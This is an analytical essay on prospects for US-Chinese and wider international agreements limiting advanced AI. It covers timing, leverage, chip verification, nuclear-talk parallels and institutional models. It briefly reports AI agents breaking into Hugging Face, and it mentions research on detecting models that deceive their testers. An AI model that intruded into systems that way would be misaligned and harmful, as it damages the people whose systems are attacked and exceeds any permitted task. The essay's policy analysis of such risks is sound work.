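In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), published by China Focus at the University of California San Diego, University of Kansas student Charlie Andrade thinks a rule could bind the roughly two dozen American and Chinese organisations at the AI frontier now, but perhaps not in five years. American tariffs on China, by contrast, had to influence some 50,000 exporters, and firms found ways around them. From 2017 to 2024, China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as firms bought more from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Chinese AI developers are already selling access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and anyone can run a powerful model once its developer has published it.

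The small number of developers would make negotiations simpler, but Andrade's count leaves out chip owners, whom an agreement would also have to bind. Chinese customers already use smuggled chips and rented data centres. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' chip purchases and instead offer them remote access to large data centres, where chips are easy to count. The American rule of November 2026 works against this by restricting remote access for Chinese companies, which gives them another reason to acquire their own chips.

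Even a few developers can be hard to control, since they are rich and Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint. The five-year figure is also a guess, since Andrade does not say how many developers would be too many. He makes the modest proposal that engineers from both countries agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities, as aviation engineers agreed on measurements before governments agreed on rules.

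### The United States still leads

*Before parity*, written for China Books Review shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, argues that the United States should shape norms while it is ahead. Under its proposal, the developer of a new model that passed an agreed capability threshold would observe a "defensive catch-up period" so that others could repair their software first. China would promise to do the same if it took the lead. In return for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to look for flaws in the software of selected Chinese firms.

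There was little time to reach an agreement. The article cites a prediction by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers would match Mythos within six to twelve months, or between about October 2026 and April 2027. A Chinese government that believed this might prefer to wait and negotiate as an equal. The article concedes that credible talks on governance may be impossible until China has comparable capabilities, as happened with the Soviet Union and nuclear weapons. American leverage is therefore a better reason to seek a few reciprocal rules now than to expect a full treaty.

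### Can a state lead without knowing that it will win?

Forethought's case for an early deal depends on uncertainty about who will win, while the case for using American leverage depends on a clear American lead. A moderate lead can meet both conditions. In Forethought's example, if the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would gain from any share above about 1,600 units, so it would still prefer an even split to the gamble. But China would accept as few as seven units, so American negotiators could demand much more than half.

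The two arguments support opposite policies, though. A government that wants leverage will try to widen its lead, for example through export controls. As the lead becomes more secure, the government has less reason to share anything. Forethought accepts that the leader may hold out for better terms, but argues that the trailing side could offer it a larger share in return for settling early. That would require the trailing side to admit how likely it is to lose.

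### The politics of 2026

Politicians have had unusual reasons to act in 2026. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, leading developers asked for tools to control the pace of progress, and Trump and Xi met three times. The Straits Times notes that Trump has only two years left in office, and he and Xi get on well. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that a pause in advanced AI development "can't wait until 2027".

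Yet in June the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an arms control agreement on AI. McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump opposes international regulation, and the series of meetings could end if the dispute over chips gets worse. The midterm elections also added uncertainty. In VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Yun Sun of the Stimson Center says that Congress can complicate China policy through hearings and investigations, but that Trump's preferences will remain influential.

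In 2025, an article in the South China Morning Post had already urged Trump and Xi to use the "current window of opportunity" after a successful round of trade talks. They signed no AI treaty, but in 2026 they agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Missing the 2025 opportunity evidently did not prevent a later one, although chips and training methods continued to spread in the meantime.

### Waiting for a warning

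Some people think governments will not accept serious limits until the danger is plain to both sides. Under an agreement they would immediately lose money, secrets and freedom of action, while the benefits depend on a threat that many officials doubt. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council predicts that AI mistakes will repeatedly kill people until a catastrophic error makes everyone reconsider. On this view, pressing for a treaty now wastes effort and may produce only empty declarations.

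An incident helps governments reach an agreement only if both believe that it could have happened to either of them and that the rival did not cause it deliberately. The Hugging Face break-in met these conditions fairly well because an American developer's agents had attacked an American company. OpenAI paused training afterwards, and two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel. But the break-in cannot fully explain that agreement, because the governments had already agreed to talk in May, partly because Mythos had alarmed Chinese officials. If the same agents had shut down a Chinese power grid, the incident might have destroyed the trust that an agreement needs.

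Nobody knows in advance when it will be too late for an agreement. Barnett's main objection to waiting is that a clear warning may come after that point, when a developer has already trained a dangerous model or hardware has spread too far for inspectors to track.

An invented example shows why both sides have a point. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that both governments would accept a limit today, and an 80 per cent chance that they could enforce it. The chance of a working agreement is then 8 per cent. If a disaster in three years raised the chance of acceptance to 50 per cent, while the chance of enforcement fell to 20 per cent, the chance of a working agreement would be 10 per cent, so waiting would be slightly better. If governments used the three years to preserve their means of enforcement and kept the chance of enforcement at 50 per cent, the chance of a working agreement would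 be 25 per cent.

Barnett recommends this kind of preparation. Governments would register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, restrict the spread of chip-making equipment, and share information about large data centres. These measures would not stop AI development, but China would probably object to the equipment restrictions because it wants its own chip industry.

### Securing a lead first

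Others favour negotiating only after the United States has secured a strong lead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would control the supply of chips, gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. He argued that its adversaries would eventually do better to join than to compete. Max Tegmark, a physicist who criticises the strategy, wrote that it was gaining support in American and allied security circles.

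In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win the race, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. He thought an earlier treaty would be unstable because, in a close race, either side could abandon it and win within months. In his view, a large lead would remove that danger, leave more time for safety work and give China a strong reason to settle.

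Anthropic has continued to defend the American lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told US senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that they approached the competition from "a position of great strength". A month later, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies. In July, however, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so he no longer appears to consider a secure lead necessary for every kind of coordination.

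In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) replied by citing the familiar dangers of losing control of AI and provoking an attack. Brakel also pointed out that Aschenbrenner himself says controlling AI much smarter than humans is an unsolved problem.

Aschenbrenner's offer to China also has a commitment problem, because if the United States were sure of winning, it would have little reason to keep its promise of non-interference. In Forethought's example, if the United States had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would demand at least 91 per cent of all resources.

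It is also unclear how large a lead would be enough. If the democracies are already very strong, they could begin negotiating now. Anthropic can answer that Chinese developers remain close to the frontier, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* notes. But a government that does not decide in advance how large a lead it needs can always find a reason to wait for a larger one.

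### The danger of haste

A hurried agreement could also be badly designed. A compute limit that was sensible in 2026 might be far too loose three years later if training methods kept improving. Negotiators who understand the technology poorly may limit the wrong thing, and a treaty that fails could discredit later attempts.

Forethought favours early deals but takes seriously the risk that governments might give away resources whose value they do not yet understand. One remedy is a review date. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But if power is shifting quickly, each side may race to be stronger when the talks reopen. Governments can reduce that risk by letting a technical body adjust the compute limit regularly while the main bargain stays in force.

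### Can a missed opportunity return?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known example of a dangerous event creating an opportunity for agreement. American, British and Soviet negotiators had failed for years to agree on a nuclear test ban. Within ten months of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty with Britain banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

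The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The Cuban Missile Crisis had made both governments more willing to cooperate, but they banned only what they could verify. A crisis over AI might also make governments more willing to cooperate, but again only on limits they could verify. If dangerous training still required large clusters, governments could limit it, but if it required only a few dozen chips, they might have to settle for hotlines and rules of conduct.

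Barnett classifies the possible losses in a similar way. He thinks a refusal of inspections, weak enforcement and the influence of AI companies are reversible. If governments lost track of hardware, it would be difficult to find again, but they could gradually regain control by registering every new chip as old ones wear out or become obsolete. He thinks better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

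### Signs that time is running out

| What may disappear | What would show it | Could it return? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the winner | The gap between American and Chinese models grows from months to years | Yes, if the trailing country catches up |
| Countable chips | Developers reproduce a frontier capability with a few hundred chips, or spread a large training run over many small sites | Hardware partly, methods almost certainly not |
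| A small number of developers | Many more than two dozen organisations train models near the frontier | Possibly, through mergers or rising costs |
| American leverage | Chinese models match the best American ones, or Huawei overcomes its memory shortage | Yes, if the United States pulls ahead again |
| Political interest | The new dialogue does not meet, or the trade truce lapses in January 2027 | Yes, after an election or a crisis |

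The number of chips needed to reproduce a known capability is the most useful of these measures because it directly affects whether inspectors could enforce a limit. Governments could measure it every year by asking their own laboratories to match an older model with as few chips as possible. If the number halved each year, governments would have about nine years before 16 chips could do the work of 10,000. If it fell tenfold each year, a treaty that took three years to negotiate would come too late to control that capability by counting chips.

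## How could more than two powers take part?

Other powers could join an agreement that the United States and China had already made, or help to run a shared inspectorate or laboratory. They could also organise among themselves and press both countries. An agreement with more members leaves fewer places to build forbidden AI, but it is harder to negotiate, and the United States and China would have to share control of it.

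### Why a third power matters

In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The limit was safe between the two countries, but it left both exposed to China, which was not a party and went on to build a large force of such missiles. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly called on other countries to accept the same ban, without success. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of cheating, but American officials also complained that the treaty limited what they could deploy in Asia.

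Weapons are also harder to balance among three states. Suppose each state wants at least as many weapons as the other two combined, in case they join forces. If states A, B and C have A, B and C weapons, then A is satisfied when A ≥ B + C, and B is satisfied when B ≥ A + C. Adding the two conditions gives C ≤ 0, so A and B can both feel safe only if C has no weapons.

A state that cares only about second-strike capability needs less than this, but still more than it would against one rival. Suppose 200 surviving warheads deter one rival, and a fifth of the state's warheads would survive a first strike. The state then needs 1,000 warheads. If it wants another 200 left to deter a second rival after retaliating against the first, it needs 2,000. Each rival would see the arsenal double and could not tell which of them the extra warheads were for. If AI made launchers easier to find and only a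 tenth of the warheads survived, the state would need 4,000.

Coalitions can also shift. Suppose any two of three equal powers can decide how to divide 100 units. If the United States and China take 50 each, Russia can offer China 60 and keep 40. The United States can then win Russia over by offering it 50. Whatever the division, two of the three could do better by making a new deal. Real alignments change more slowly, and whether this is reassuring depends on how the third power aligns. It would discourage bids for dominance if it always sided with whichever power was in danger of being dominated, but if it is firmly attached to one side, the other feels outnumbered.

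Each additional government can also refuse to sign. If each has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all accept is 81 per cent for two governments, 59 per cent for five and 12 per cent for 20. Majority voting can ease this problem once a treaty is in force, but the strongest states seldom let others outvote them on security.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, nearly twice China's share. Much of that capacity probably serves American companies, but the host governments decide whether inspectors may enter the data centres.

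### The nuclear talks among three

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump wants its successor to include China. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. An equal ceiling at China's level would require the United States and Russia to give up nearly nine tenths of their arsenals, while a freeze would keep China's arsenal permanently smaller than theirs. China has long insisted that the other two make large cuts before it accepts any limit.

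Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for about 90 minutes. It was the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. Their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, three of which concern UN reform, refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no steps towards limits.

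The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) traces the formula about nuclear war to Reagan and Gorbachev in 1985 and notes that the five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russian leaders still made nuclear threats during that war.

China's position may have moved a little. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi's published statement left out the usual demand for deep cuts first. But Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will reduce his arsenal by 2,000 weapons. The New Indian Express' *Trump, Putin and Xi conclude historic trilateral talks in China* reports that he put the American total at about 4,000 and the Chinese at 400 to 500. The United States would therefore still have at least four times as many weapons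 after such a cut. Trump's American figure is lower than Kang's, perhaps because he left out retired warheads. If his account is accurate, China has kept its condition but attached a number to it, which makes it easier to negotiate over.

Xi also asked for regular high-level exchanges and for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises among the three countries, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The declaration provides for neither. Putin said afterwards that the three had not agreed to meet regularly in this format, according to Expert's *Владимир Путин выступил на пресс-конференции*.

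Unrelated disputes ended earlier talks that the United States held with China and with Russia. China declined to continue nuclear talks after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia over Ukraine. Either dispute could also stop a dialogue among all three.

The declaration does not mention AI. Putin told reporters that the three had discussed it and had broadly agreed to pay attention to some of its uses, so that those uses would not threaten security. The headline from the Russian news agency Prime, *Лидеры России, Китая и США договорились о безопасности использования ИИ* (2026), calls this an agreement on the safe use of AI, but Putin described no commitment. The Chinese readout's promise of closer cooperation on AI came from the separate meeting between Xi and Trump, which kept Putin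 waiting, according to The Straits Times.

The planned nuclear dialogue would still be a sensible place to discuss military AI. Russia was not a party to the 2024 US-Chinese statement on human control over nuclear use. A promise not to interfere with nuclear command and control would also work better if the United States, China and Russia all made it. If American engineers found an intruder in an early-warning network, they might not know whether it was Chinese or Russian, and a promise from only one of those countries would not resolve the doubt.

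### Who would belong, and who would decide?

Proposals for wider AI agreements mostly follow one of five patterns.

| Design | Members | Decisions | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Nearly all states | Majority of a board on which the technical leaders sit | Inspects, and reports violations to the UN Security Council |
| Research body like CERN | States that pay for it | One vote each | Runs shared computers and does research |
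| Consortium like Intelsat | United States and its partners | Votes in proportion to investment | Builds and operates advanced AI |
| US-Chinese core | The two leaders, then as many others as possible | Consensus of a small council | Limits training and research |
| Middle-power coalition | States other than the two leaders | Agreed among the members | Withholds supplies, closes markets or threatens retaliation |

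### An inspection agency

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's board has 35 members and can find by majority vote that a state has broken its inspection agreement. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. No single government could have stopped the board's decision, though any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed the sanctions.

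The strongest states accepted nuclear inspections partly because the inspections applied mainly to others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to open their facilities. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, since most frontier training takes place there. Both might still prefer an agency to a purely bilateral arrangement, because international staff in a data centre are easier to accept than the rival's officials, and because the agency would also monitor other countries. But a report against either country would go to a Council where that country has a veto. In practice, each country's main reason to keep to the terms would be the prospect that the other would start racing again.

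An agency could begin with a less divisive task. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI propose that the world build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work on demand. Governments could prepare it without agreeing that they will ever need to use it, and it would also help against terrorists. However, preparing it would involve many of the same chip records and inspections as a halt, so governments that object to intrusion would have to be persuaded at the start.

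### A shared laboratory

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest accelerators alone. Each member has one vote and pays according to its national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

The two AI leaders have no comparable need to pool their money. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. A laboratory of CERN's size could not keep up with them, and if it found a better way to train powerful models, publishing the method would make it available to everyone.

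A jointly funded laboratory would be better suited to safety research than to building advanced models. American and Chinese developers could both use a reliable method for detecting when a model deceives its testers, and neither would have to reveal its best model to help pay for one. A member that left would lose its share of the computers and its influence over the research. That penalty is weak, but the member would have promised little. Politics can disrupt even pure science, though. CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

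### A consortium led by the United States

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed in 2025 that an international project to build artificial general intelligence could learn from Intelsat. The United States and its partners created Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide network of communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the United States began with 61 per cent of the votes.

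The voting rule limited the power of that majority. Important decisions needed a share of the vote at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, which meant 73.5 per cent at the start. The United States could block any such decision but needed partners to pass one. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Substantive decisions needed either two thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. The United States could block a two-thirds majority alone, but it could not by itself stop the other board members from passing a decision by the second route.

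An AI consortium would have to settle how votes are divided and what majority a decision needs. If Washington held 52 per cent of the votes and a simple majority decided everything, the other members' votes could not change any decision. If decisions needed 60 per cent, Washington could still block any proposal, but to pass one it would need the support of partners holding at least 8 per cent.

The United States might accept this to share the costs and to secure the allied companies that supply its chips. Its partners would gain access to the best models and some say over their use. After a few years they would also have invested money and be running public services on the consortium's models, so leaving would be expensive. None of this restrains the United States much. If it already had the chips, the engineers and the finished model, its partners could do little about a broken promise.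 They would be in a stronger position if some of the data centres were on their territory.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. The two satellite networks did each other no harm, but two AI consortia would be in an arms race involving more countries. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if the United States races for unilateral control of AI, and low under a coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements and concern a national project, but a consortium that excluded China would give Beijing much the same reason for fear, and its members would control more of the world's supply chain than the United States does alone.

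### A US-Chinese core

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would start with the two leading powers and rely on their combined influence to bring in nearly every other country. It would offer those countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refused could face economic sanctions or visa bans. States with significant power or particular leverage over AI development could join the Executive Council, but only a small number of governments would need to agree to change the rules, so that the council could react quickly.

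This design appeals to Washington and Beijing mainly because it lets them keep the most control. It also creates a conflict between fairness and enforcement. Since the council decides by consensus, a third permanent member could block an inspection just as the first two can. Other countries would therefore either follow rules they cannot change or gain a say in a council that is less able to act. A joint US-Chinese laboratory would seem even less fair to other countries, because they would all depend on two governments for the best model.

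Sanctions would also work better against some countries than others. A country that imports all its chips could develop little AI if other countries stopped selling to it. Russia has years of practice in evading Western export controls, so some chips would get through a ban on sales. It also has a large nuclear arsenal, so nobody could safely bomb a forbidden data centre there. It would be worth offering Russia something in return for its cooperation, even if its AI developers stayed far behind.

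### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers, meaning states with enough wealth, technology or supply-chain position to influence AI development, could also act without waiting for the United States and China. Amadori and colleagues (2025) propose that middle powers form a coalition and press both countries to stop short of superintelligence. The coalition could withhold supplies, restrict access to its markets, or deter them by threatening retaliation.

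Control of supplies is the most impressive of these levers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies dominate the supply of several chemicals needed to make chips. Even a small coalition could use such a position, because the Netherlands alone could stop the sale of new EUV machines. But the country that stops its sales would bear nearly all of the loss, so the other members would have to compensate it.

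An embargo on both the United States and China would slow American developers far more than Chinese ones. China already cannot buy ASML's best machines, and American controls have cut it off from most foreign high-bandwidth memory. The United States still depends on both, directly or through the factories that make its chips. Washington would therefore see the embargo as favoring Beijing. To be even-handed, the coalition would have to put pressure on China through trade, for example by refusing to import Chinese cars and electronics until Beijing accepted the same limits.

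The members would also be threatening the United States, which protects them. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops, and ASML's machines use light sources made in California, so Washington could retaliate quickly. So far, many of the relevant states have moved closer to the United States. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI, with Japan, South Korea and Britain among its first members. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

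The coalition would have the most influence where leaders were already divided or undecided. Threats of sabotage or war would probably not change their minds. But if an American president wanted a limit and domestic opponents objected that other countries would take over the work, a promise by a group of suppliers not to do so would answer part of that objection.

### What already exists

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy. The dialogue is a forum for governments, companies and researchers, and the Assembly scheduled the forum's first session for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military AI. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and Russia.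 The United States and Paraguay voted against.

The Security Council, which held a session on AI in September 2026, can make decisions that legally bind every UN member, a power the new bodies lack. It could therefore apply a limit on training runs to countries that never signed one. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision, so the Council could extend a rule that the United States and China both accepted to other countries, but could not force either of them to accept one.

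In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, which Trump skipped (Regan, 2025, *China’s Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*). Chinese officials present the organisation largely as a way to share technology with developing countries, which would have good reason to join if it offered them models and training. The United States would have little reason to join a body based in Shanghai and built around China's priorities. Unless the organisation gained inspection powers, it would do more for China's influence than for arms-race stability.

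Military AI has its own series of summits, known as REAIM, for "responsible AI in the military domain". Support from the great powers has declined with each one:

- At The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action.
- At Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint. The United States was among them but China was not.
- At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Neither the United States nor China signed.

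Nine months after A Coruña, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in major military operations. The two governments may therefore have objected to the forum, or to making promises in front of third parties, more than to the principle of human control.

The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China, Russia and India have not. It is not legally binding, and its measures include testing, training and a responsible chain of command. The first version also included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the American government removed that passage before other countries endorsed the text in November 2023. The broadest American initiative on military AI therefore omits the only military commitment that the United States and China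 have both published in matching words.

### What other governments want

India wants access to AI and a voice in the rules, and is wary of commitments on weapons. It hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where it stressed the spread of AI to poorer countries. In December 2023, only India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it objected to a permanent division between countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not. It would see a very similar division in an AI council with two permanent members, and might consent only if it had a seat.

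European governments are more willing to accept binding rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP generally have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. American companies that sell in Europe must comply too, which makes the Act the most practical example so far of using market access to influence foreign companies. Europe also wants its own AI capacity. In February 2025 the Commission announced €20 billion for very large AI computing centres and compared the plan to CERN.

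Europeans also resent being left out. After the Shenzhen meeting, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, complained that the real global powers were the United States, China and the European Union, and that Trump, Xi and Putin disagreed about almost everything (Impacto Castex's *Xi, Trump y Putin celebraron una cumbre sobre desarme nuclear*). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), the meeting also unnerved the governments of smaller countries, which suspect the three men of wanting to divide the world into spheres of influence.

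Putin presents Russia as a leading AI power. He told reporters in Shenzhen that Russian companies had "global advantages", as quoted by Prime, and called his country a good partner for others that want to develop AI (KP.RU's *Путин прокомментировал конкурентные преимущества России в области ИИ*). The claim is hard to believe, because Russia has no model known to be near the frontier. But Russia has a strong interest in American and Chinese AI, which would threaten its main source of power if it could find its submarines and mobile launchers. Russia would gain from limits on such systems, and from a seat at talks where its nuclear weapons give it more influence than its chips do.

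The Gulf states are rich in energy and capital and want to become centres of AI computing. In November 2025 the American government approved chip sales to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, each equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300s. The Gulf governments would probably oppose a treaty that left expensive new data centres idle. But they would gain from a promise not to attack data centres, since Iran bombed two American-owned ones in the region in March 2026. Inspectors would need their consent, which they could trade for continued access to chips.

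### Breadth or speed?

Events since 2023 support the claim that inclusive bodies cannot bind the United States and China, the leaders in AI. The United States voted against the UN panel, neither country endorsed the A Coruña text, and each can veto any order from the Security Council. The two governments made their few commitments on AI in bilateral meetings.

Inclusive bodies can still be useful. A limit on AI requires customs officers to stop chips in Malaysia, officials to admit inspectors in Abu Dhabi, and buyers to refuse the products of a forbidden project. Governments that helped to write a rule are more likely to enforce it against their own companies. A scientific panel with members from many countries could also give these governments reason to believe that the danger is real. They might not believe it if they heard it only from the two countries that would profit most from keeping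 AI to themselves.

The stability of a two-power deal would depend on how far behind other countries are. More than 100 countries joined the three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but France and China refused, and China tested its first atomic bomb the next year. The treaty survived because the Chinese arsenal stayed too small to upset the balance between the superpowers. The US-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles, which did not bind China, ended after China had had three decades to build its own.

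MIRI estimates that if frontier AI were halted, newcomers could catch up in only a couple of years. The United States and China could start a halt alone, but they would almost immediately need the chip-making countries, which could delay newcomers by refusing to supply them. The countries that host large data centres would have to join soon afterwards, bringing the total to perhaps a dozen governments. An incident channel would need only the United States and China at first. A rule about nuclear command and control would be useful between the two, but much safer if Russia also took part.
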